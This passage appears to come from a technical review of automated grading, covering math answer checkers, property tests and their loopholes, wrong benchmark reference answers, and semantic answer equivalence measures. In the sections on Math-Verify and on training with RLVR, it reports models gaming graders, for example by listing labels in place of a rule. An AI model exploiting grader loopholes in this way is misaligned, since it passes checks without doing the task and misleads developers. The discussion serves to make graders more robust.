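The same rule can fall into different categories. If a student answers a set of linear equations with M⁻¹v, leaving the inverse and the multiplication undone, a teacher may consider the work nearly finished or not started. Even the order of the terms in a sum can matter. Bradford and colleagues point out that a power series should be written 1 − x + x² − x³ + …, and that a teacher would object to the same terms in a jumbled order.

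Their 2010 paper applies the scheme to partial fractions, where the task is to split a fraction into a sum of simpler ones. The question is to split (x − 3)/((x − 2)(x² − 1)). Since x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), the denominator has three factors, and the answer needs one term for each. To find the number above x − 2, remove that factor and put x = 2 into the rest, which gives (2 − 3)/(2² − 1) = −1/3. Doing the same for the other two factors gives

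1/(x − 1) − 2/(3(x + 1)) − 1/(3(x − 2)).

The paper considers three imperfect replies. The first substitutes into a memorised formula but leaves the arithmetic undone, with terms such as (2 − 3)/((2² − 1)(x − 2)). The second, (x + 5)/(3(x² − 1)) − 1/(3(x − 2)), is correct and tidy, but its first fraction still needs splitting. The third, 2/(x − 1) − 4/(3(x + 1)) − 2/(3(x − 2)), has the right form but is twice the correct answer. A zero test accepts the first two and rejects the third, so it can't distinguish an answer with unfinished arithmetic from one that still needs splitting.

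Bradford and colleagues therefore propose three checks for questions that require a particular form. A syntactic check tests whether the reply has that form, a mathematical check tests whether it is correct, and a pedagogic check uses the rule categories to test whether the student has finished the work. The half-split reply fails the syntactic check, the doubled one fails the mathematical check, and the one with undone arithmetic fails the pedagogic check.

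The required form is often harder to define than it seems. If "factored" means "written as a product", a student can factor x² − 1 as 1 × (x² − 1). Ruling out trivial factors still leaves several meanings. The polynomial x⁸ + 16x⁴ + 48 equals (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ + 12), but x⁴ + 4 splits further into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2), and both quadratics split again if complex numbers are allowed. The paper counts five possible meanings of "factor" for this polynomial. Whoever writes the question has to choose one and decide how to grade a student who factors further than required.

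Graders need to check for the required form and for unfinished arithmetic separately. Suppose a question asks for an upper triangular matrix, which has zeros everywhere below its main diagonal. If a student writes 3 − 3 below the diagonal, the matrix doesn't visibly have the required form, but 6 − 6 above the diagonal, where any number is allowed, is only unfinished arithmetic.

STACK now lets authors choose the free rules for each question. STACK's *Rule-based answer tests* describes a test, added in 2021, that turns off automatic simplification, applies only the author's chosen rules to both answers until nothing changes, and then compares the results. Suppose the question asks for the prime factors of 1,617 and the reference answer is 3 × 7² × 11. With the rule x¹ = x, the test also accepts 3¹ × 7² × 11¹. Two more rules, for zero powers and for multiplying by 1, let it accept 2⁰ × 3¹ ×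 5⁰ × 7² × 11¹. It still rejects 1,617, which a zero test would accept. An author could imitate the venial category by running the test twice and deducting marks if the student's answer passes only with the extra rules. But authors can only choose from STACK's list of rules, which has none for expanding brackets.

### Math-Verify's one-way comparisons

Math-Verify has no list of rules for each question, but its asymmetric comparisons serve a similar purpose. Hugging Face made the program reject an inequality when the reference answer is an interval, so that a model in training can't earn the reward by repeating the inequality in the question.

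This rule depends only on the type of answer, since the program never receives the question. If the question is to solve |2x − 3| < 1, a model that outputs 1 < x < 2 has solved the problem, but it gets no reward if the reference answer is (1, 2). The `allow_set_relation_comp` setting allows the match in both directions, which would be sensible for a benchmark whose questions don't already contain the solution.

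The other asymmetry, between a bare number and a chain of equations that ends in it, has a different cause. Hugging Face explains that whether a chain is working or an equation that is itself the answer is hard to determine automatically. Math-Verify therefore uses the reference answer as its guide and assumes it is already in the preferred form. A developer who passes the two answers in the wrong order will get different verdicts.

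A grader with access to the question could reject any reply that matches the expression in the question, ignoring only the order of terms. This would catch a copied answer such as (x + 1)² in reply to "expand (x + 1)²", but it would miss 1 × (x² − 1) in reply to "factor x² − 1", so the grader would still need to test for the required form.

### Testing the property instead of comparing

An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v for which Av is a multiple of v. Any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, so if the reference answer is (1, 2, 3), then (17, 34, 51) is equally correct. The difference between the two vectors doesn't show whether the student is right. The grader can instead multiply the student's vector by A and check whether the result is a multiple of that vector, which requires no reference answer.

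The same approach works for antiderivatives. Both sin²x/2 and −cos²x/2 are antiderivatives of sin x cos x, and they differ by 1/2. The grader can differentiate the reply and compare the result with sin x cos x. That comparison still requires a zero test, with all its limits, but the constant difference no longer causes a false negative.

STACK's *Asking students to solve equations* gives the example 2x² + 11x − 5/4 = 0, whose roots are (−11 ± √131)/4. Comparing the student's set of roots with the correct set element by element can fail when the student writes the roots differently, so STACK recommends substituting each of the student's numbers into the equation and checking that the result is 0. The program can then also show the student which numbers are wrong.

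Substitution shows that every number in the reply is correct, but not that the reply includes every solution. The empty set passes because it contains no wrong numbers. STACK therefore adds a test that counts the student's solutions. The question writer also has to decide how to count repeated roots, since a student could otherwise reach the right total by entering one root twice.

Systems with infinitely many solutions need the same two tests. The solutions of x + y + z = 3 form a plane, which one student might correctly describe as (1, 1, 1) + a(1, −1, 0) + b(0, 1, −1) and another as (3, 0, 0) + a(1, 0, −1) + b(2, −1, −1), where a and b can be any numbers. To check the second reply, the grader tests (3, 0, 0) and the two points found by adding each vector to it. Because the equation is linear, if these three points satisfy it, so does every other point in the description. Bradford and colleagues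 note that this is a proof, unlike WeBWorK's check at five random points. The grader then tests for completeness by checking that neither vector is a multiple of the other. A reply with (1, 0, −1) and (2, 0, −2) would contain only correct solutions but describe a line instead of the whole plane.

A first integral is a quantity that stays constant as a system changes over time, such as the energy of a swinging weight. For the system x′ = y, y′ = −x, one first integral is V = x² + y², because its rate of change is 2xy − 2xy = 0. 5V, V + 7 and V³ are also first integrals, though they are not equal to V. *FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to find first integrals and checks each candidate by differentiating it. During training, any valid first integral earns the full reward, however different it looks from the reference answer. Because the check needs no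 reference answer, it can also be used on new systems. The model proposes up to 70 candidates, and the program tests them one by one until it finds a valid one.

Constants also have a zero rate of change, so the definition in *FISolver* has to exclude them. Most of these tests have a similar loophole:

| The question asks for | Test | Useless reply that passes |
|---|---|---|
| an eigenvector of A | Av is a multiple of v | the zero vector |
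| an antiderivative of f | its derivative is f | ∫ f dx, left unevaluated |
| the roots of an equation | each number satisfies it | the empty set |
| a first integral | its rate of change is 0 | the number 7 |
| the factors of a polynomial | they multiply back to it | 1 and the polynomial itself |

The unevaluated integral only restates the question, so a grader that uses a property test must also check the answer's form. Formal mathematics has the same difficulty. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a benchmark of problems written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some of its problems leave a blank for the answer. Lean can verify that an answer leads to a valid proof, but not that the answer is meaningful. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, a solver could fill the blank with "the smallest number with that property", show that such a number exists, and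 prove the statement without ever finding the number.

The property a grader checks can also be weaker than the one the teacher had in mind. When the question is to reduce an invertible matrix to triangular form by row operations, Bradford and colleagues suggest checking that the determinant is unchanged, apart from its sign. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant −2. A student could calculate the determinant and write down the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −2) without reducing anything. This answer is correct, because row operations can produce that matrix. But the teacher wanted to test the method, which can't be done by checking only the final matrix.

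### Checker programs

Organisers of programming contests have long used property tests. When a problem has many valid outputs, they write a checker that reads the input and the contestant's output and tests whether the output meets the problem's conditions. In a shortest-route problem, for example, the checker can follow the contestant's route, add up its length, and compare only that length with the organisers' answer.

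*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to training language models. It includes 400 types of task, many adapted from programming contests, each with a program that generates problems and another that checks replies. A Sudoku puzzle may have more than one solution, so the checker tests the rows, columns and blocks instead of comparing the grid with a stored one. For integration, the generator picks a function and differentiates it to make the question, so the original function is a correct answer and the generator doesn't have to integrate anything.

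*MathConstruct* (2025) does the same for mathematical constructions, where the problem is to produce an object with certain properties. It defines a valid solution as any object that the problem's verification function accepts, so a bug in the function changes the problem. Suppose the task is to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. A function that only tests whether each step follows a link would accept a route that goes back and forth between two points.

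*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics problems, guards against such bugs. Its developers generate a Python checker for each construction and audit it with the help of a language model. The audit compares the code with the original problem, the instructions to the model and a sample construction, to see whether the checker still tests the same mathematical claim. If the instructions are at fault, the problem goes back for rewriting, and if only the code is at fault, the developers generate a new checker.

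### Wrong reference answers

The errors so far come from the comparison, but the reference answer can be wrong too. If a share w of the reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 1 − w, or 91% when 9% are wrong. At that error rate, a model that solves 30% of the problems loses less than 3 points, if its failures are unrelated to the errors in the reference answers. Wrong reference answers therefore lower a model's score more as the model improves.

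Some errors come from the programs that compute the reference answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined RuleArena Tax, a tax benchmark whose instructions don't allow a certain amount to go below zero. The program that computed the final answers left this rule out, and adding it changed 27 of 300 reference answers, or 9%. The audit also found a final reference amount of $8,200 in OpenExempt, a benchmark about protecting property from creditors, that was higher than the maximum given elsewhere in the benchmark's data. At least one of these two figures must be wrong, but the audit doesn't determine which is legally correct.

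Estimates of how many reference answers are wrong depend heavily on how the auditors choose the questions. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a hand check of 100 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. Three reference answers were wrong, and five were incomplete because they left out other acceptable answers. The sample included 25 questions from the ordinary part of the dataset on which the grader had marked the model wrong, and all three wrong reference answers were among them. The error rate was therefore 3% over the whole sample but 12% in that group. A higher rate is expected there, because a grader that relies on a wrong reference answer will mark a correct answer wrong.

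Models' disagreement with the answer key is still weak evidence that the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question as suspect if at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the reference answer. GPT-5.4 then checked nearly 1,000 suspect questions against authoritative sources. It found the reference answer wrong in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%, with most of the rest uncertain. Replacing the reference answers with the models' majority answers would have introduced far more errors than it removed.

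For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 of 308 problem cases to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. The 194 cases include ambiguous questions as well as wrong reference answers. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying whether the formula used Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. The formula multiplies two of them together, so the stored answer and the model's answer can differ by a factor of four and each be correct under a different reading.

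For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. There, 86 of the 98 questions they reviewed were flawed, and removing those raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Much of that rise is arithmetic. If a model scores 47.3% on 202 questions, removing 86 that it always fails raises its score to about 82% without any new correct answers. The remaining questions may also include some where the model matched a wrong reference answer, since nobody reviewed the questions it passed.

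The results for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, are more convincing because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered them. They repaired 29, removed one, and kept the same grader. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, so flaws in the benchmark had made the model look much less capable than it was.

Experts make mistakes on their own problems too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. Each problem gave numerical values for its quantities, so that the grader could compare numbers instead of formulas. At first, several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to be wrong. Chandra and colleagues consulted the physicists who had written those problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists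 corrected the errors, all of those answers were right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

They also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and widened the answer key to accept the choices the models had made. That was fair to the models they tested, but a new model could make another reasonable choice and be marked wrong. A developer who repeats the test would need to check failures on these two problems by hand.

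### From students to trained models

Many of these practices work for language models. Benchmark developers can state the required form in the question, test correctness and completeness separately, and use a checker when a question has many valid answers. They can also run their checkers on the reference answers, which would expose some wrong keys before they test any model.

Partial marks are harder to transfer, because a training method may rescale them. In the standard version of GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi set it out, the program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. Suppose three of four rollouts get 0 and the fourth gets the 0.7 that a teacher would give for the wrong derivative 2 sin 2x cos 2x. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so the method reinforces this wrong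 answer almost exactly as strongly as it would a correct one with a reward of 1. If three rollouts get 1 and the fourth gets 0.8 for leaving 2 × 2 unmultiplied, the method discourages the fourth as strongly as if it had scored 0.

The biggest difference is who writes the answers. A teacher knows roughly what students will write, sees their replies, and hears complaints when the program marks a correct answer wrong. Few students will try the zero vector or 1 × (x² − 1), and a teacher who notices such an answer can change the test before the next class. A policy produces a huge number of rollouts, and training reinforces whatever the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which a policy can't learn to trigger, from systematic ones, which it can. The loopholes in property tests are systematic, and many replies that exploit them are short and easy to produce.

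Gupta and Joshi describe such a case from a benchmark in which models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the reply gave the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A list of labels passes this check without stating a rule, just as the empty set passes a check that looks only for wrong roots. Before training, a developer can test the checker with replies such as an empty answer, a zero, a constant, a copy of the question, and a list of the examples.

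## The same meaning in words

A checker program can differentiate a formula or follow a route, but it can't test a statement in ordinary language this way. Suppose the question is whether Nikola Tesla graduated from university, the reference answer is "no" and the reply is "He never graduated from the university". The reply is correct but shares no words with the reference answer, so a grader has to compare meanings to accept it. Several relations between texts can count as "the same meaning".

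### Four relations between answers

- Paraphrase: two sentences say the same thing, as "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" do.
- Entailment: if one sentence is true, the other must be true as well. "The Louvre is in Paris" entails "The Louvre is in France", given that Paris is in France.
- Co-reference: two expressions stand for the same thing, such as "the NFL" and "the National Football League".
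- Answer equivalence: two worded answers convey the same relevant information as replies to one particular question.

Paraphrase and entailment hold between whole sentences, so a grader that uses them first has to combine a short answer with its question. In reply to "What is the evening star?", "Venus" becomes "The evening star is Venus". None of the replies below is a paraphrase of the reference answer, but they differ in the other relations:

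| Question | Reference answer | Reply | Entailment | Co-reference | Answer equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the evening star? | Venus | the morning star | both ways, given some astronomy | yes | usually not |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | France | from reference answer to reply | no | no |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Shakespeare | Shakespeare, who was born in London | from reply to reference answer | yes | depends on the rules |

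The morning star and the evening star are both Venus. The philosopher Gottlob Frege made the pair famous in 1892 by pointing out that learning they are the same object is a discovery, unlike learning that the evening star is the evening star. If someone asks "What is the evening star?", "the morning star" is a true answer but little help if they want to know what kind of object it is. It would be a good answer to "What else do people call the evening star?"

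The direction of entailment matters too. If the reference answer for the location of the Louvre is "Paris", a grader that accepted whatever follows from it would accept "France", "Europe" and "somewhere on Earth". Requiring the reply to entail the reference answer rules these out. But when the reference answer is "Shakespeare", that rule would also accept "Shakespeare, who was born in London", because a reply entails every claim it contains. This reply names the right author but adds a false detail, since Shakespeare was born in Stratford-upon-Avon.

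### Exact match and token F1

As late as 2022, research on question answering relied almost entirely on two measures that ignore all these relations, according to Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. One is exact match, usually after removing capitals, punctuation and articles. The other is token F1, which counts shared words (tokens). If the reply has m words, the reference answer has n, and they share s, then precision is s/m, recall is s/n, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

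F1 = 2s/(m + n).

This F1 scores the wording of a single answer, unlike the F1 for detecting unit errors in an earlier section, which counted verdicts.

Suppose the question is "What did the 1998 trial show about the drug's safety?" and the reference answer is "The drug was safe in the 1998 trial". The reference answer has six words, not counting articles.

| Reply | Words | Shared | F1 | Correct? |
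|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug was not safe in the 1998 trial | 7 | 6 | 12/13 = 0.92 | no |
| The drug was safe in the 1989 trial | 6 | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 | no |
| No patient came to harm | 5 | 0 | 0 | yes |

A negation or a wrong date alters an answer by only one word, so F1 stays high. Some researchers set an F1 cutoff for marking answers correct. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) counted short phrases as correct if F1 exceeded 0.5. This rule would accept both wrong replies here and reject the correct one. They didn't use the rule for full sentences, which share too small a proportion of their words with a short reference answer.

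### Answer equivalence

Bulian and colleagues replaced word counting with a definition of what a grader should accept. Given the question and the passage that contains the answers, a reply is good in place of the reference answer if it

- contains at least the same relevant information, and
- adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

This relation is asymmetric, so despite its name it is not an equivalence relation. For example, the reference answer to why so many plant species grow in Warsaw is just "location". A reply explaining that Warsaw lies where several large floral regions meet can replace "location", but "location" can't replace the fuller reply. The fuller reply has a token F1 of only 0.14.

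Whether two answers mean the same thing also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question is which types of teachers are retiring most, but not if the question is who is retiring. Occasionally it depends on the passage. "Queen Bees" and "women" are equivalent answers to a question about who Tesla thought would run the world, because he uses "Queen Bees" as a metaphor for women in the passage.

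Bulian and colleagues used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They took models' answers that failed exact match and asked raters whether each was completely different from the reference answer and, if not, whether it conveyed at least the same information. They collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples. Two ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time, so the definition is clear enough for people to apply. Raters found 55% of the answers that exact match had rejected equivalent to the reference.

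Bulian and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the raters' verdicts. They call the result BEM (BERT matching). On held-out examples, BEM agreed with the raters on 89.7% of verdicts. Exact match agreed on 54.7%, and token F1 on 76.0%, or 82.9% with a cutoff tuned on the training data. Here is how the measures scored three question-answering models:

| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | Human raters |
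|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

BEM comes closest to the human scores, but it isn't precise enough to rank the top two models, Luke and XLNet. The human raters scored them 0.1 points apart, while BEM and exact match both put them about a point apart.

Training BEM in different ways shows how much each part of the definition matters in practice. A version that saw only the two answers was right 89.3% of the time on one model's predictions, and adding the question raised this to 90.7%. So most pairs in this dataset can be judged without the question, but some need it. Adding the passage lowered accuracy to 89.5%, possibly because few examples depended on it and the extra text was long. Making the verdict symmetric lowered accuracy more, from 89.7% to 84.6% on the held-out examples.

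The models in these tests copied their answers from a passage, so a longer answer usually had more true information. A model that writes freely can add a middle name or an exact date that nothing in the passage supports. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepted such additions. A grader trained on copied answers can therefore learn to favor more detail, and accepting detail that is false violates the second condition of the definition.

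### Two names for one thing

Co-reference is hard to grade because it often depends on facts about the world that aren't in the words. In one example from *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022), the reference answer is "National Football League" and the reply is "the NFL". Exact match and token F1 both score the reply 0, although human raters called it definitely correct.

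Researchers tested a cross-encoder, a model that reads both answers together, and measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Among the pairs that the cross-encoder scored very low although the raters judged both answers correct, the largest group of errors involved different names for the same thing or other references to it. The cross-encoder also scored numbers inconsistently, giving "11" and "eleven" a similarity of 0.09 when "11" came first and 0.89 when "eleven" came first.

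Training on about 40,000 pairs of names of American public figures only slightly improved the embedding measure's rank correlation with human labels, from 0.21 to 0.25, on answers that shared no words with the reference. A stage name may have nothing in common with a legal name, so a model can match them only if its training data connected the two.

Storing the other names with the reference answer is more reliable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests question answering over several turns, and its grading prompt lists aliases that each count as a full answer. A question writer still has to check the list against the question, because a general list of names for Venus could include "the morning star".

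### The same words with a different meaning

A paraphrase detector takes two sentences and decides whether they say the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so token F1 gives the pair a perfect score of 1. The example comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

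A program made pairs by swapping words in real sentences, and a language model filtered out clumsy results. Swapping usually changed the meaning, so Zhang, Baldridge and He also machine-translated sentences into German and back, which mostly produced true paraphrases. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments included only pairs on which at least four agreed.

BERT trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on the PAWS pairs from the same source. Only 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that answered "paraphrase" every time would have done about as well. In the ordinary Quora data, 80% of pairs with the same words are paraphrases, so word overlap predicts paraphrases well in training but poorly on PAWS. When about 12,000 PAWS pairs were added to its training data, BERT scored 85% on PAWS and did no worse on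 ordinary pairs. A simpler model that ignored word order couldn't learn from the added PAWS pairs.

*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) addresses the opposite problem by collecting paraphrases that share as few words as possible. A grader needs to pass both kinds of test, because a developer could otherwise fix one bias by creating the other.

### Two-way entailment

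Two statements that entail each other must be true or false together, so two-way entailment is a natural test of shared meaning. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect answers a model is making up. They sample several answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and measure how widely the meanings vary.

The test takes the question into account. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris", though the word alone entails nothing. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither, then tested the other direction. An answer joins a group if it and the group's first member entail each other, and starts a new group if it fits none of the existing ones.

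A simple version of semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i and each group holds answers with the same meaning. Suppose a model gives ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", all worded differently, of which eight mean Canberra and two mean Sydney. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. Grouping by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50. Semantic entropy measures only how much the answers vary in meaning, so a model that wrongly said Sydney every time would have an entropy of 0.

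Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording. Grouping answers by meaning clearly helps, even though the entailment test makes errors.

One such error came from a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly classified the model as making things up. A grader that required strict two-way entailment would also reject the detailed explanation of Warsaw's flora that Bulian and colleagues' definition accepts.

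For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which at least one answer must entail the other and neither may contradict the other. This groups "1998" with "1 October 1998", but the rule isn't transitive. The answer "1998" also matches "5 May 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998", so the groups can depend on which answer the program reads first. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses strict two-way entailment in a training reward. It links every matching pair and treats all connected answers as one group, so the order doesn't matter, but a single mistaken link can merge two groups with different meanings.

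The test's accuracy also depends on the model that judges entailment. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) examined small models trained specifically to recognise entailment. These models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was brief, such as "It is Paris", and the other stated the same fact in a longer sentence. A general embedding model made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which only the key fact differed, such as Paris and Madrid.

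Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads each answer together with its question and places correct answers close to each other and far from wrong ones. Using it in existing uncertainty methods improved 120 of 126 results. A language model labelled the training answers correct or wrong by comparing them with the reference answers, so the encoder may have learned some of that model's mistakes. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also adds the question to each answer, but uses an existing encoder trained to recognise similar sentences.

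### Marking students' short answers

Teachers need to know more than whether an answer matches. SemEval-2013, an international competition in language processing, had a task where programs compared students' answers with reference answers and sorted them into five categories. The organisers combined it with an established contest in recognising entailment. In this invented example, the question is why a bulb goes out when someone opens the switch, and the reference answer is "Opening the switch breaks the circuit, so no current flows through the bulb."

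| Category | Student's answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | There's a gap in the circuit, so the current can't get round. |
| Partially correct or incomplete | The current stops. |
| Contradictory | The open switch lets the current through. |
| Irrelevant | Copper is a good conductor. |
| Outside the subject | I don't know. |

A grader that only marked answers right or wrong would reject the last four, but the student who wrote "The current stops" needs different help from the one who thinks an open switch lets current through.

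Studies of automated marking usually compare the program's agreement with human markers to the humans' agreement with each other. Raw agreement can be misleading if most answers get the same mark, so many studies report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgments about whether an answer met a marking criterion, but their kappa was 0.82. These figures imply that two reviewers guessing at random would have agreed about 69% of the time if they had marked the criterion as met as often as the real reviewers did.

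When answers are marked on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a difference of two marks four times as heavily as a difference of one. The review *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) prefers it to correlation, which can be high even when the marks disagree. If a program gave every student two marks fewer than the teacher did, its marks would still correlate perfectly with the teacher's.

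In three studies from 2026, the gap between models and human markers varies a lot:

| Answers marked | Kappa between humans | Kappa between model and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian entrance exams | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.64 |
| University exam on Linux commands (weighted kappa) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Short factual and mathematical answers | 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.93 |

The entrance-exam figures come from *BLUEX v2*, in which the model's most common error was giving credit that the humans withheld. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), every model agreed with the teachers less than the teachers agreed with each other. A structured marking scheme improved every model's agreement, and agreement was highest on the simplest level of question.

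The figures for short answers come from *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), in which two people independently marked 400 answers. Checking a short answer against a stored fact is probably easier than deciding whether an explanation deserves a mark, so the model's human-level result on short answers doesn't carry over to exams. The result also varies among short answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the kappa between the two people fell to 0.85.

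Results from one classroom may not carry over to another either. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes agreement as specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines 890 agreement figures for language models, but they all come from children's answers to the same ten questions. Schools would need to test a model on their own questions before using it for marking.

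### How factual benchmarks grade answers

SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, avoids many of these problems by requiring each question to have a single answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). For example, question writers had to ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, not just where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right answers to "where".

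A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and returns one of three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, and "not attempted" if it does neither. Under the grading prompt, a reply can leave out details that the question makes clear. For example, "San Francisco" is correct when the question asks for a city and the reference answer is "San Francisco, California", and a reply may omit "meters" if the question specifies that unit.

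Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader rejected 56 of those answers, but 15 of the 56 turned out to be correct. Although the grader rejected under 2% of the correct answers, these errors made up more than a quarter of its rejections because the person was nearly always right.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. To find weaknesses in the grader, they ran it ten times on each reply with a setting that makes its output more random, then read the replies that got the most inconsistent grades. Some were correct answers with extra information, such as a reply that named the right governor of Assam and added the dates of his term. Others were approximate numbers, vague refusals, or claims that the information didn't exist.

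Under the new prompt, the grader should consider only the part of the reply that answers the question and ignore the rest unless it contradicts the reference answer. By this rule, "Shakespeare, who was born in London" is correct. Under the SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, a reply is instead incorrect if it adds a false claim. The same reply should therefore fail, but the reference answer, "Shakespeare", doesn't include his birthplace, so the grader has to check that claim using its own knowledge.

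Numerical questions now come with a range of acceptable answers. Small counts must match exactly, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. For a count of 8,282 volunteers, the grader accepts 8,199 to 8,365. Oddly, when a question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the grader accepts any number between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157.

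Haas and colleagues also changed the rule for replies that list several guesses. The original prompt marked "Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" as an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The new prompt marks a reply like this as not attempted, unless it settles on one of the options. Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that listing guesses brings no benefit, and it still earns no credit. But SimpleQA's main score is

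F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n),

where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. An incorrect answer adds 2 to the denominator and an unattempted one adds only 1. A model with 50 correct answers and 50 lists of guesses would score 0.50 if the lists count as incorrect and 0.67 if they count as not attempted.

The original prompt is still in use. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) applies it to the first 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with GPT-4o as the grader. Scores from the two prompts aren't directly comparable, even on the same replies.

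Human checks of other recent graders are mostly reassuring. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a model that saw the question, the reference answer and the reply agreed with a human on 120 of 124 answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The human couldn't decide on three more. Agreement was lower, at 92.8%, in *ListQA* (2026), where a model graded 3,313 items from answers written as lists. Kappa was 0.79, and the model's scores were slightly lower than the human ones.

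### Checking the passage instead of the reference answer

All these graders depend on the reference answer, so they may reject a correct reply that the reference doesn't cover. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to accept too many wrong answers when they grade without a reference.

If the answer has to come from a given passage, a grader can check the reply against the passage instead. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) compared the two approaches on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. About half have no answer in the passage, and the model is supposed to leave those blank. By exact match, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2%.

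A separate language model, GPT-6 Luna, then graded the failures in two tests. In the first, for questions with an answer, it compared the reply with the reference answers without seeing the question or the passage. In the second, it saw the question, the passage and the reply but no reference answers, and judged whether the passage supported the reply and whether the reply fully answered the question. Each test gave a score from 0 to 1, and a reply needed at least 0.95 to pass.

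| Replies to answerable questions that failed exact match | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 888 | 599 |
| Passed against the reference answers | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| Passed against the passage | 95.3% | 94.0% |

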